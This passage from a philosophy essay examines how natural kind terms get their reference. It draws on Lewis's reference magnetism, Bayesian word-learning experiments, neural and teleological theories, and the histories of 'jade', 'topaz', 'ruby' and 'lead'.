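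He could answer that human beings are not the distinct kind the accusers were trying to name. The accusers did not call all their neighbours witches, and those who escaped accusation could serve as foils. That gives the right result, but the theory then depends on whom the accusers meant to exclude, as well as on what explains the properties of those they accused. He also considers one kind that did include all the accused, namely people whom others treated as witches. He suggests that in a society that believed in hereditary witchcraft, classifying people in this way could create something for the word to refer to.

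### Are some properties easier to mean than others?

In *Non Naturalism and Reference*, Suikkanen asks what "semantic glue" binds moral words to the properties they stand for. Causal theorists look to the event of naming for the glue that binds "cat" to cats. In papers from 1983 and 1984, David Lewis suggested that part of the glue lies in the properties themselves.

Lewis thought that a few properties, such as mass and electric charge, mark perfectly real similarities between things. He called these properties perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. He proposed that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word means. The correct interpretation of a language is then the one that best balances the eligibility of meanings against fit with how speakers use their words. Later philosophers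 named this idea reference magnetism.

Eligibility helps rule out the gerrymandered classes that no finite set of samples and foils could exclude. The class of all presented nephrite and all unpresented jadeite fits the speaker's use of "tam" perfectly, but its definition is more complicated than nephrite's, so it is less eligible. Lewis answers Kripke's sceptic in a similar way, since "plus" has a simpler meaning than "quus".

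Putnam argued that adding a constraint on reference achieves nothing, because the words that state the constraint are open to reinterpretation like any others. Lewis replied that speakers do not have to state or believe the constraint. It only has to be true that eligible properties are easier to mean. Causal theorists can say the same about causes. The reply seems right, but critics can still ask why the structure of the world should help determine what people mean.

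Eligibility is much less useful for choosing between nested kinds. A definition of nephrite would start with the structure that all amphiboles have, then add a composition and a dense mesh of fibres. The definition of amphibole is therefore shorter, which makes amphibole more eligible, although a speaker might well be naming nephrite. Nobody can define *echidna* or *monotreme* in the language of physics, so it is hard to compare their eligibility. Speakers' use of the word could decide between the kinds, but a newly introduced word has hardly been used.

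J. Robert G. Williams argued in 2007 that Lewis's measure of naturalness can give absurd results. The definition of an ordinary word like "cat" in terms of fundamental physics would be immensely long. An interpretation on which our words are about mathematical objects could have shorter definitions and still make the same sentences true, so it might count as better by that measure. A defender would need a different measure, perhaps one that gives kinds like *cat* some credit for the explanations in which they figure, but *feline* and *mammal* also figure in good explanations.

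In a 2014 paper, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects reference magnetism and denies that it was Lewis's theory of what words mean. On his reading, words get their meanings from the beliefs and conventions of the people who use them, and naturalness matters mainly in determining what those people think. If so, naturalness can help explain why "echidna" names echidnas only by explaining why the namer was thinking of echidnas rather than monotremes.

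## Do the ways people perceive and learn settle it?

Devitt made his remark about psychology in 2015, while discussing why people who perceive an object focus on the whole and not a part. Psychologists have studied that question, and also how people choose between nested kinds such as *Dalmatian*, *dog* and *animal*. In most of their experiments, a participant hears an unfamiliar word for an object and has to work out what else the word applies to. This task differs from naming, because the hearer is looking for a meaning that the word already has. But namers learned most of their words from other people, and the habits that guide them as hearers might help settle what they mean when they introduce a word.

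### Whole objects and basic-level kinds

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) reviews several experiments showing that children have such habits from an early age. In one, by Ellen Markman and a colleague, three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object and not a noticeable part of it. In another, three-year-olds who learned a new word for a German shepherd tended to apply it to a poodle rather than a bone, even though dogs are associated with bones.

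Children can also use a contrasting sample to work out what a word means. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed children towards a blue tray and an olive green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half still remembered which colour it went with about five weeks later. By saying "not the blue one", the adult had ruled out one tray and also indicated that colour was what mattered.

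The philosopher Marga Reimer uses the preference for whole objects to argue that the qua problem for proper names is spurious. On her view, people name only whole objects by default, so a causal theorist doesn't need a description in the namer's mind to explain why "Nana" names a cat and not part of one. This is plausible for names, since there is normally only one whole cat in front of the namer. The preference doesn't help with kinds, because a whole echidna is both an echidna and a monotreme. Reimer allows that natural kind terms may have a genuine qua problem.

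The nearest equivalent for kinds is a preference for what psychologists call the basic level. Basic-level kinds, such as *dog*, are neither very broad nor very narrow. Their members resemble one another closely and differ clearly from other things. Dalmatians, by contrast, resemble other dogs in most respects, and animals in general have little visibly in common. Markman suggested that people assume a new noun names a basic-level kind unless they have reason to think otherwise.

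If namers have the same preference, it would explain why *echidna* does not name all monotremes. Echidnas look much like one another and very little like platypuses, so for most people *echidna* is probably a basic-level kind and *monotreme* is not. The preference would also explain why one word covers all four living species of echidna. The rule that a word names the narrowest kind including its samples could not always explain this.

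However, Xu and Tenenbaum report that psychologists disagree about whether children have this preference. They also point out that the preference would make words like "Dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn, because neither names a basic-level kind. People do learn those words, and somebody once introduced them, so the preference can only be a default. It is also unclear what the default would be for the green stone that a speaker called "tam". Someone with no training in mineralogy might most naturally classify it as *stone*, while a jeweller might classify it as *nephrite*.

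### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum wanted to know how people learn words for kinds at other levels. In their first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke a foreign language, to find the objects he wanted. On each trial they saw one or three photographs showing examples of a made-up word, such as "fep". They then picked out the other feps from 24 new photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

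The single samples were a Dalmatian, a green pepper and a yellow truck. On other trials, the Dalmatian appeared with two more Dalmatians, with a terrier and a mongrel, or with a toucan and a pig. The sets of vegetables and vehicles had the same structure. The table describes the results in terms of dogs, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Samples of "fep" | Dogs of other breeds chosen | Other animals chosen |
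|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", most participants treated "fep" as a word for dogs. After seeing three, they treated it as a word for Dalmatians. In both cases, they chose about 95 per cent of the other Dalmatians. But the two additional Dalmatians had not ruled out any kind, because every kind that included the first Dalmatian, such as *dog* or *animal*, also included the other two.

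Xu and Tenenbaum repeated the task with 36 three- and four-year-olds, using toys instead of photographs. Some children saw one sample for each word, and the others saw three. Children chose 40 per cent of the other basic-level objects after one sample and 6 per cent after three closely matched samples. They were less inclined than adults to extend the word from a single sample, but they narrowed its meaning in the same way.

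### How samples can favour the narrower kind

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing as a response to a suspicious coincidence. It would be surprising for three feps chosen at random all to be Dalmatians if "fep" meant *dog*, but not if it meant *Dalmatian*.

They make this precise with what they call the size principle. Suppose that somebody picks *n* samples at random from the kind the word names, and can pick the same thing more than once. If the kind has *K* members, the probability of picking any particular member is 1/*K* each time. So if a kind includes all the samples, the likelihood of those samples is:

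P(samples | kind) = (1/*K*)ⁿ

If a kind excludes even one of the samples, its likelihood is zero. The learner multiplies each kind's likelihood by its prior probability, which is how plausible the kind was as a meaning before any samples appeared. The learner then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get that kind's new probability.

The green stone provides a simple illustration. Suppose the relative sizes of *nephrite*, *amphibole* and *mineral* are 1, 10 and 100, and that a hearer's prior probabilities for them are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. These numbers are invented, and they make the hearer strongly inclined towards *amphibole* at first. After one piece of nephrite, the three products are:

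- nephrite: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- amphibole: 0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08
- mineral: 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001

They add up to 0.181, so the probability of *nephrite* is 0.1/0.181, or about 0.55. The fractions 1/10 and 1/100 apply again with each additional sample.

| Kind | Before any sample | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrite | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Amphibole | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
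| Mineral | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Under the strict rule for samples and foils, no number of nephrite samples could rule out *amphibole*. The size principle doesn't rule it out either, but it makes *amphibole* very unlikely after only three samples. If the second stone had been black hornblende instead, the likelihood of *nephrite* would have fallen to zero, and the probability of *amphibole* would have been about 0.999.

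The prior probabilities do more than rank these three kinds. As Xu and Tenenbaum recognise, if every possible class of objects had the same prior probability, the best hypothesis would always be the smallest class that fits, which contains only the samples, and the hearer would never apply the word to another stone. The size principle therefore works only if something has already excluded gerrymandered classes or made them very improbable.

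Xu and Tenenbaum exclude these classes from their model by considering only groups in a branching hierarchy, which they built from similarity ratings that the same participants gave after the word-learning task. This is a reasonable way to predict what people will do, but it takes for granted which things people find similar. A philosopher who wants to know why people can think of dogs as a group at all would need a further explanation.

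### Did the result hold up?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that the narrowing had more to do with memory and attention than with probability. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown the three Dalmatians side by side, which makes it easy to compare them and notice their spots. In everyday life, people usually come across the things a word applies to at different times and places.

Spencer and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 19 adults, showing the samples side by side, and got the original result. Participants chose 48 per cent of the basic-level matches after one sample and 11 per cent after three very similar ones. They then showed 20 other adults the three samples one at a time, for a second each. These participants chose 31 per cent after one sample and 53 per cent after three, so the effect reversed. A third experiment used six samples instead of three, and participants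 still did not narrow the word's meaning.

This was a serious challenge, because the size principle applies equally whether samples appear together or one after another. But Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study saw the single samples first, whereas participants in the sequential experiments started with the sets of three.

In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) separated these changes in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They varied the order of trials, whether samples appeared together, whether trials of the same type came in blocks, and whether a new name accompanied each set of samples. They measured the effect in standard deviations, counting it as positive if participants generalised less after three samples than after one. The table gives the range of results for the two changes that matter most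 here.

| | Single samples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Samples side by side | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Samples one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was large whenever the single samples came first, even if the other samples appeared one at a time. When the sets of three came first, it disappeared or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank thus reproduced both earlier findings, and they attributed the difference mainly to the order of trials. Spencer and colleagues had tested the effect of order in two supplementary experiments and concluded that it made no difference. But the gap between one sample and three was only about 8 percentage points in one of those experiments and 4 in the other, compared with 38 in their first experiment, and this drop fits Lewis and Frank's explanation better.

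Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who had just seen three Dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth, which would explain why they generalised so little from it. Puzzlingly, they did so even when the additional Dalmatian had a different name. Lewis and Frank suggest that people may have paid little attention to the names. Their explanation for the slight reversal is also speculative. The narrowing itself seems well established for adults on this task, but these 12 experiments did not test children.

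### Whose kind is it?

The size principle assumes that the samples come from the kind the word names. Suppose instead that someone takes stones from a riverbed where every stone is nephrite and asks the speaker whether each is tam. The speaker will say yes every time, whether "tam" names nephrite, amphiboles or minerals. The likelihood of his answers is therefore 1 for all three kinds, and the probabilities remain 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 however many stones he accepts.

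People seem to be sensitive to this difference. Lewis and Frank cite earlier experiments in which learners narrowed a word's meaning only when a teacher who knew the word had chosen the samples. The number of samples matters to a hearer because it is evidence of what the teacher meant.

For the same reason, the size principle can't explain what made the teacher's word name that kind. A hearer uses it to calculate how probable the samples are on each hypothesis about what the word already names, but someone introducing "tam" has no existing meaning to discover. If he chose the stones because he was thinking of nephrite, he had singled out nephrite before the calculation began. If he picked them up just because they were nearest, the calculation doesn't apply.

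A hearer who follows the size principle can also be wrong. A speaker might mean amphiboles but be able to find only nephrite. After three stones, the hearer would be 99 per cent confident that he meant *nephrite*, and she would have misunderstood him. This counts as a misunderstanding only if there is a fact about what he meant that does not depend on her calculation.

Perhaps the namer's habits of generalising settle which kind the word names. If he would call every amphibole "tam", that could be what makes the word name amphiboles. The experiments would then bear directly on the qua problem, because they show how people generalise. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who names nephrite and can't tell it from jadeite will call some jadeite "tam" too, and the proposal needs a way to count this as an error without first assuming what the word names. Dispositions also come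 in degrees. After being shown one Dalmatian, participants chose about three quarters of the other dogs and a tenth of the other animals, and no kind has those members.

People may also generalise differently when they introduce a word than when they learn one. Everyone in these experiments was trying to find out what Mr Frog's words meant. Nobody asked participants to invent a word for the Dalmatian and then say what else it applied to. Such an experiment would be easy to run and would be better evidence about namers.

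### Is there a fact about the namer's brain?

Penelope Maddy argued in 1984 that the fact causal theorists need can be found in the namer's brain. Jutronić quotes her account of how people come to see a triangle. Repeated viewing first produces a group of connected nerve cells, or cell assembly, that responds to the top corners of triangles. Other assemblies then develop for the corners at the base. A larger assembly later combines these and responds to the whole triangle, although the smaller ones can still work separately.

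Maddy says that without these assemblies, looking at a triangle causes only a brief, chaotic burst of activity. With them, it causes a longer, more organised response, and the person perceives the triangle as a triangle. Learning a word connects an assembly for samples with an assembly for the word. Jutronić applies this to the cat called Nana. A namer attending to the cat, to her colour, or to her as an animal will be in a different brain state in each case. So there is a fact about which of them the name is for, and it doesn't consist in the namer having a description in mind.

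Maddy considered the objection that no theory of cell assemblies can explain what reference is, because creatures with different brains, or with none, might also refer to things. She replied that she needed only to explain how human reference can be determinate. That seems enough to answer the qua problem, which is about how words like "echidna" in fact got their meanings.

Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke's sceptic, raised a different objection in 2006. He argued that Maddy does not explain how events in cell assemblies relate to mental states, such as thinking of something as a triangle. She could say that mental states are just events in the brain, or that they do not exist, but Kusch finds both options unacceptable. Jutronić replies that Maddy clearly intends the first. Maddy does not require everybody's triangle assembly to be physically alike, only that triangles produce one physical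 type of stimulation in each person.

This answers Kusch's question about which option Maddy would choose, but not why an assembly is about one thing rather than another. Some pieces of pyrite look just like gold to an untrained namer and would activate the same assembly. If the assembly is about whatever activates it, "gold" includes pyrite. A causal theorist will want to say that it is about whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples that produced it, but those samples had two underlying natures, that of the element gold and that of its only stable isotope.

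Douglas's reply to Kusch's sceptic, which relies on the conditions under which a community accepts a word, does not settle such choices either. He denies that the conditions for accepting "individual" entail a particular meaning for it. They only exclude strange uses such as "quindividual". That may be enough to answer the sceptic, but *monotreme* is not a strange kind, and solving the qua problem requires a reason to exclude it.

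Dan Ryder's 2004 theory is more specific about how a brain could distinguish nested kinds. It relies on a model of the cerebral cortex called SINBAD ("Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites"). Dendrites are the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. In the model, each dendrite of a cell adjusts until its contribution matches those of the cell's other dendrites. The contributions can match only if the dendrites' inputs are correlated, as when one dendrite receives signals from the sight of manes and another from the sound of neighing. If the correlation is no accident, something in the world explains it, and Ryder holds that the cell comes to represent whatever that is.

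He applies this to the choice between *horse* and *animal*. Neighing, manes, hooves and a certain shape go together because of the evolutionary history of horses. The ability to move spontaneously goes together with other features of animals because of a much older evolutionary history. A cell represents horses if the first set of correlations guided its adjustment, and animals if the second set did, even if horses were the only animals the person had met.

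This resembles Reinikainen's proposal that a word names the kind that best explains what the namer perceives. Ryder's version has an advantage because the kind named depends on the features that trained the cell, not on those the namer perceives at the moment of naming. Someone who already knew cats well and named one in the dark could still be naming cats. But the theory requires repeated encounters. When Mallon's Adam sees his first elephant, none of his cells has adjusted to elephants, so Ryder would have to say that Adam cannot name them yet or that he does so in some other way.

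The theory also does not always single out one kind. Manes and hooves go together in zebras and donkeys too, so a cell that adjusted to those two features alone might represent the whole horse family. Ryder says only that there will normally be a fact about which kind explains a cell's adjustment. A person who sees a horse may also have two active cells, one that represents horses and one that represents animals, and something has to connect the new word with one cell and not the other. The theory does at least turn part of the qua problem into a question that neuroscientists could investigate.

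They could not answer all of it. An experiment might show that cells in the cortex adjust as Ryder's model predicts, but not that a cell represents the source of the correlations rather than, say, everything that activates it. Jutronić quotes the philosopher William Lycan's remark that principles of this sort "are philosophy, not science". Devitt may be right that psychologists must find the mechanism by which "echidna" became connected with echidnas, but somebody still has to argue that this mechanism determines reference.

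### What is perception for?

Devitt and Sterelny suggested such a principle in the second edition of their textbook. They proposed that a namer grounds "rabbit" in rabbits, and not in mammals, because the naming involves a perceptual state whose biological function is to represent rabbits. Teleological theories, which explain representation by biological function, usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection favoured it for doing. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, for example, but its function is to pump blood.

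Sterelny had worked out part of this idea in a 1990 book. He asked whether a person's first concept of red stands for the colour, a particular shade of it or an intensity of light. A ripe tomato reflects different light at noon and at dusk, but it still looks red because the visual system corrects for the illumination. Sterelny concluded that the system's function is to track the colours of surfaces. This explains why the concept does not stand for an intensity of light. It less clearly rules out a particular shade, since a tomato's exact shade is as stable as its redness.

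Karen Neander developed a more exact theory in 2017. As Jutronić reports it, a state R of a perceptual system represents C if and only if the system has the function of producing R in response to C, in virtue of its being C. Miller's causal theory also relied on an "in virtue of" phrase. Neander can explain the phrase by natural selection, which can favour a system for responding to one property even when others always accompany it.

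But her own example suggests that this may help little with kind terms. A frog snaps at flies, and her theory implies that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, not a fly or frog food, because the frog's eye responds to those features and would respond the same way to a small dark pellet. By the same reasoning, a person's visual state on seeing a rabbit would represent a furry thing with long ears. A toy rabbit can also fit that description, but Devitt and Sterelny needed a state that represents rabbits.

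Neander limits the theory to perceptual states simpler than concepts, and describes the step from these to human thought as a separate problem. One of her suggestions about that step is that averaging the shapes of many cows, or of many carrots, would probably produce something recognisable. She thinks this is partly why such categories count as basic and are apparently easier to learn than others.

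The suggestion would explain why a namer's brain favours *echidna* over *monotreme*, because averaging echidnas would give a recognisable shape and averaging echidnas with platypuses probably would not. It would also group the different species of echidna together. Sterelny's version adds that causal contact with real animals is still necessary, since some tigers do not look like typical tigers and something else could. A rough perceptual image would then select the level of the kind, and the samples would supply its underlying nature.

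This combination is more promising for animals than for substances. Gold, water and nephrite have no characteristic shape to average. Colour and texture could replace shape, but white and green nephrite differ in colour, while green jadeite can look much like green nephrite.

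## What happens when one kind turns out to be two?

English speakers call both nephrite and jadeite "jade", and a chemist first showed in 1863 that they were different minerals. The invented word "tam" raised the question of whether a speaker who points only at nephrite has named nephrite or something broader, and speakers of real languages have faced that question too. When people who had a word for one of these stones came across the other, their word might already have applied to it or excluded it. Or perhaps nothing they had said or done settled the matter, and they had to decide.

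Causal theorists usually expect one of the first two answers to be right, even if nobody knows which at the time. But several philosophers have used the history of science to argue that the third is often right. If so, the qua problem sometimes has no solution, because the word did not name one kind rather than another until speakers chose.

### How two stones came to share a name

"Jade" is a European word, and translators use it for the Chinese word *yù*. The two words have different histories.

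People in China have worked jade for as long as 10,000 years, according to *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a history of the stone's names by four gemmologists. About 3,000 years ago, people began collecting nephrite in the Kunlun Mountains and in the rivers that run down to Hetian, an oasis in what is now Xinjiang. Hetian's near-white stone became the standard for judging all other *yù*.

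Jadeite arrived much later, because China has no known deposits of it. Reports of a green stone from Burma go back to the thirteenth century, but regular trade began only in the eighteenth, after several armies sent by the Qianlong emperor had failed to seize the mines. The Chinese called the vivid green stone *fei cui*, after the kingfisher. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012) adds that the Chinese understood that it differed from the stone of Hetian.

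In the sixteenth century, Spaniards learned that people in Mexico and Central America wore a stone as a cure for colic, and they called it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the loin". French writers turned *ijada* into *jade*. By the middle of the seventeenth century, the American supply had disappeared. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *jade by any other name*, Europeans forgot the stone but remembered its name, which they applied to carvings arriving from China. Those carvings were nephrite, whereas the American stone had been jadeite. Hughes and Leelawatanasuk's article cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007) for the identification of the American stone.

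The French chemist Alexis Damour separated the two minerals. In 1846 he published an analysis of a white "oriental jade" and concluded that its composition was closest to tremolite. After French and British soldiers looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860, pieces of bright green jade reached Paris. Damour wanted to know whether the green stone differed from the white only in colour, and in 1863 he reported that it was a separate mineral, which he named *jadéite*. He put it in the wrong mineral family, but he was right that it was not nephrite. Mineralogists have used separate names ever since, but jewellers and museums still call both stones jade.

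If the first samples alone determined what a word names, "jade" would have named jadeite from the start, and Europeans would, oddly, have been wrong for two centuries to call Chinese nephrite "jade". Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, writes that the word's history "verges on the bizarre" and takes it to illustrate Kripke's remark that a word can shift from one real reference to another. Multiple grounding would explain the shift, since by 1800 Europeans had presumably used the word far more often in front of Chinese nephrite than in front of the American stone.

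Damour's own papers make it doubtful that the same reasoning applies to "jade", which might then have come to name nephrite alone and exclude his green stone. In passages translated by Liu and colleagues, Damour described "jade" in 1846 as a generic name for stones sharing properties such as hardness and a compact structure. He listed three sorts, two of which he took to be composite rocks. European mineralogists were therefore already using "jade" for stones that they believed to be of different kinds. For them, the word probably covered jadeite before 1863, and Damour's analysis changed only what they knew about the stone.

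### Did Chinese speakers have to decide?

Putnam wrote in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that the word "jade" applies to two minerals, although the Chinese do not recognise a difference. On the usual reading, he thought the original samples included both minerals, so the word named both. "Water" would be different, because everyone who introduced it was pointing at H2O.

Joseph LaPorte, a philosopher of biology, thinks Putnam had the history wrong. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), he argues that scientists often find that a word's samples belong to several kinds that the word could plausibly name. They then refine the word's meaning using facts that the namer could not have foreseen. In his view, when scientists announce that whales are not fish, they have partly discovered something about whales and partly settled how to use "fish".

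Levy, reviewing LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, summarises its argument about jade. For thousands of years the Chinese word applied only to nephrite. Craftsmen knew nephrite well and saw at once that the Burmese stone was different. They were like a traveller from Earth who discovers that the lakes on Twin Earth contain XYZ, not H2O. If Putnam were right about such a traveller, the craftsmen should have refused to call the new stone by the old name. Instead, after some debate and uncertainty, they extended the name to it. LaPorte concludes that their earlier usage allowed either decision, and that we too could decide to call XYZ "water" without making a mistake.

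Levy objects that LaPorte's jade example is underdeveloped, because LaPorte doesn't explain how much the difference between nephrite and jadeite matters to Chinese speakers. English speakers sometimes call koalas "bears", but nobody infers that "bear" names a kind that includes koalas. Similarly, if Chinese speakers distinguish the two stones, their calling both "jade" may not show that the word names a kind that includes both.

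They do mark it, since *fei cui* has its own name. But a koala is not strictly a bear, whereas gemmologists in China do class *fei cui* as *yù*. Liu and colleagues report that *yù* also covers agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and other carving stones. They say these stones share virtues such as beauty and the toughness that intricate carving requires.

If *yù* was already that broad when the Burmese stone arrived, the craftsmen would have recognised the stone as a new variety of *yù* without extending the word. Putnam would then have been right that the word covered both stones, but wrong that the Chinese saw no difference between them. However, the debate and uncertainty that LaPorte reports suggest that the word did not clearly apply to the new stone, since speakers would otherwise have had little to debate. Whether the word was extended depends on what eighteenth-century speakers called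 *yù*, and present usage is only weak evidence for that.

LaPorte thinks that the facts limit what speakers can decide but don't always leave only one option. Zoologists could have declared that monotremes are not mammals, because monotremes lay eggs, or could have given up the word "mammal" altogether, as they have given up treating "algae" as the name of a kind. But they could not correctly have decided that whales are rodents.

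He also doesn't think that any of this refutes the causal theory. He discusses the qua problem briefly and considers it harmless, because a namer can use a description. When Henry Fairfield Osborn introduced "Tyrannosaurus rex" in 1905, he explicitly named the species of a certain fossil. The kinds dinosaur and animal are not species, so he can't have named either of them. This works because Osborn, a palaeontologist, had the concept of a species, which the first people to name tigers or gold lacked.

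LaPorte's more useful point is that a theory of reference should recognise as much indeterminacy as the language contains, and no more. So if usage in 1700 left open whether *yù* included jadeite, a theory that also leaves it open may not be at fault. But a theory that left open whether platypuses are echidnas would face a serious objection, because they clearly aren't.

### Yellow topaz and red ruby

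In Levy's summary, LaPorte also compares two gems. People first applied "topaz" only to a yellow stone. When they found blue stones with essentially the same microstructure, they called those topaz as well. "Ruby" went the other way. Rubies are red crystals of the mineral corundum, and corundum also occurs in blue and other colours, but nobody calls a blue crystal a ruby. (Jewellers call it a sapphire.)

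With jade and an ordinary case of fool's gold, the two gems fill every combination of structure and usage.

| | Speakers applied the old word | Speakers withheld the old word |
|---|---|---|
| New samples shared the old structure | Blue topaz | Blue corundum ("ruby") |
| New samples had a different structure | Jadeite (on LaPorte's history) | Iron pyrites ("gold") |

Sharing a structure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a name. This is a problem for the view that pointing at samples always names the microstructural kind. LaPorte thinks speakers' decisions made topaz a natural kind and ruby an artificial one.

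But the contrast doesn't show that the decisions were free. People may have used "ruby" from the beginning for red stones and "topaz" for a kind of stone whatever its colour. In that case, earlier usage had already settled what each word applied to, and later speakers just followed it. To show that "topaz" was open, LaPorte needs evidence that the opposite decision would have fitted its earlier use equally well. Stanford and Kitcher's recipe even makes ruby look like a fairly natural kind. If the namer lists "red", the common constituent includes the chromium that makes corundum red, and chromium is not what makes blue sapphire blue.

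### Is "jade" still a natural kind term?

In *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018), Françoise Longy argues that "jade" is a natural kind term today, even though it covers two minerals. She rejects the suggestion that the word now means something like "tough green or white carving stone" and that its reference depends on that description alone. She argues that existing accounts of jade, including LaPorte's, are inconsistent, and that the main principles of theories of natural kind terms imply her view. She also uses thought experiments to argue that the word behaves as natural kind terms do.

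She explains this by distinguishing two sorts of natural kind. Chemists and mineralogists use scientific kinds, such as jadeite and nephrite. Common kinds, such as jade, are broader and less uniform, but they are not arbitrary, because people can use them in inferences and explanations. A carver who learns that a stone is jade can infer that it will probably hold a thin edge without chipping. The inference is justified for both minerals because each has interlocking crystals.

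Jewellers don't classify a stone as jade by its looks alone. In April 2012, three of the Guangzhou article's writers bought white pebbles in the city's jade market from traders who seemed to be selling nephrite from Hetian. Laboratory tests showed that a carved piece and two of the pebbles were nephrite, but that several others were glass, with a specific gravity of 2.53 against 2.95 for the nephrite. Hughes and colleagues call the glass an imitation of jade, not a new variety of it.

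This counts against a description that mentions only appearance, but not against every description, since "tough rock that takes a polish" would exclude glass too. A better test would be to consider a third mineral that was as tough and attractive as the other two, but tough for a different reason. If experts would have to investigate before deciding whether to call it jade, the word is not simply short for a list of desirable qualities.

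Longy's distinction helps explain how "jade" can be useful while covering two minerals, but it makes the qua problem harder. If common kinds count as natural, someone who points at a piece of nephrite may be naming nephrite, the amphiboles or jade, and restricting the candidates to natural kinds no longer excludes jade. The namer's interests could decide between them. Hacking stresses that Putnam always allowed for this, since in Putnam's account two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and what is important depends on people's interests. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. It is not a compound and its exact proportions don't matter, but alchemists had good reason to treat any two batches as the same liquid.

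Hacking believes that Putnam thereby cut the qua problem short from the start. That seems too generous to Putnam. Interests explain why a carver and a mineralogist might name different kinds from one stone, but a speaker may have no interest that distinguishes two candidate kinds. A carver who has only seen nephrite, for example, may have no reason to care whether his word would also cover jadeite.

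### Lead that was too light

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann expected such gaps in most empirical words. In 1945 he wrote that most of our concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions", a feature he called open texture. In his example, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. Waismann thought the existing meaning of "gold" would not settle whether to call it gold.

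Open texture differs from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because men can lose their hair one strand at a time, with no sharp point at which they become bald. The *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, which Schloeder quotes, illustrates open texture with "mother", although there is no gradual series of cases between mothers and other women. For most of history, the woman whose egg became a child also gave birth to it. Since doctors learned to transfer embryos, these can be two different women, and the old meaning of "mother" doesn't settle which of them it applies to.

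Schloeder argues that something similar happened to "lead" in 1913. The British chemist Frederick Soddy was studying the series of substances into which radioactive elements decay. Radium eventually decays into a stable substance that chemists then called Radium G. Its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, whereas the measured weight of ordinary lead was 207.1. But no chemical method could separate Radium G from lead once the two were mixed. Until then, chemists had assumed that anything chemically inseparable was a single substance with a single atomic weight.

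Chemists could describe the discovery in at least two ways. Soddy predicted that all such end products of radioactive decay should be "lead". He also reported that his colleague Alexander Russell had suggested a year earlier that Radium G was a different element that couldn't be separated from lead. In another paper of the same year, Soddy wrote that ten places in the periodic table held over forty distinct elements. Chemists now say that Radium G is lead-206, one isotope of the element with atomic number 82. Schloeder finds that both ways of speaking remained in use for about a decade, and that nobody in the published record argued over which was correct.

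### If the reference was fixed, why did nobody look it up?

From this episode Schloeder constructs an argument against the causal theory. Its target is the principle that a successfully introduced kind term refers to exactly the things that share the relevant inner constitution of the original samples. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If there is a fact about whether Radium G is lead, scientists ought to discover that fact and not decide it.
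2. The chemists of the time did what scientists ought to do.
3. If "lead" refers to everything with a certain inner constitution, there is a fact about whether Radium G is lead.
4. "Lead" does refer to everything with a certain inner constitution.
5. So there is a fact about whether Radium G is lead (from 3 and 4).
6. So scientists ought to have discovered whether Radium G is lead (from 1 and 5).
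7. So they did discover it, and did not decide it (from 2 and 6).

Schloeder thinks the historical record contradicts the last line. The chemists adopted the wording that suited them, apparently to keep one element in each place in the periodic table. Since the argument is valid, one of the first four lines must be false, and he rejects the fourth.

Schloeder also directs the argument against LaPorte, who accepts that scientists change the meanings of kind terms but keeps the causal theory of how the terms first get their reference. If Schloeder is right, these two views conflict, because scientists would not have been free to choose a term's reference if the first samples had already fixed it.

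#### Chemists chose a word

A causal theorist could deny the first premise. Soddy and his colleagues discovered that Radium G behaves chemically like lead and weighs less. Once they knew this, they only had to choose how to talk about it, and they could do that without ignoring any fact.

Schloeder replies that the choice would have affected the facts. Suppose "lead" had always referred to everything with 82 protons, so that Radium G was lead. If chemists had followed Russell, they would have made "Radium G is lead" false to tidy up their terminology, and redefining words to remove inconvenient facts is bad science.

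This reply seems to rest on a confusion between a sentence and the fact it expresses. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Many people then stopped calling Pluto a planet, but its size and orbit did not change, and astronomers did not conceal or overlook anything. Russell's wording would have been just as harmless, since chemists could have described the same atoms and weights in either vocabulary.

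Schloeder anticipates something like this and answers that if a true sentence of the form "this is lead" doesn't state a fact for scientists to follow, the causal theory no longer explains anything about science. That is a problem for philosophers who used the theory to show that chemists discovered what gold had been all along. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what the word referred to before chemists started choosing which kind it named.

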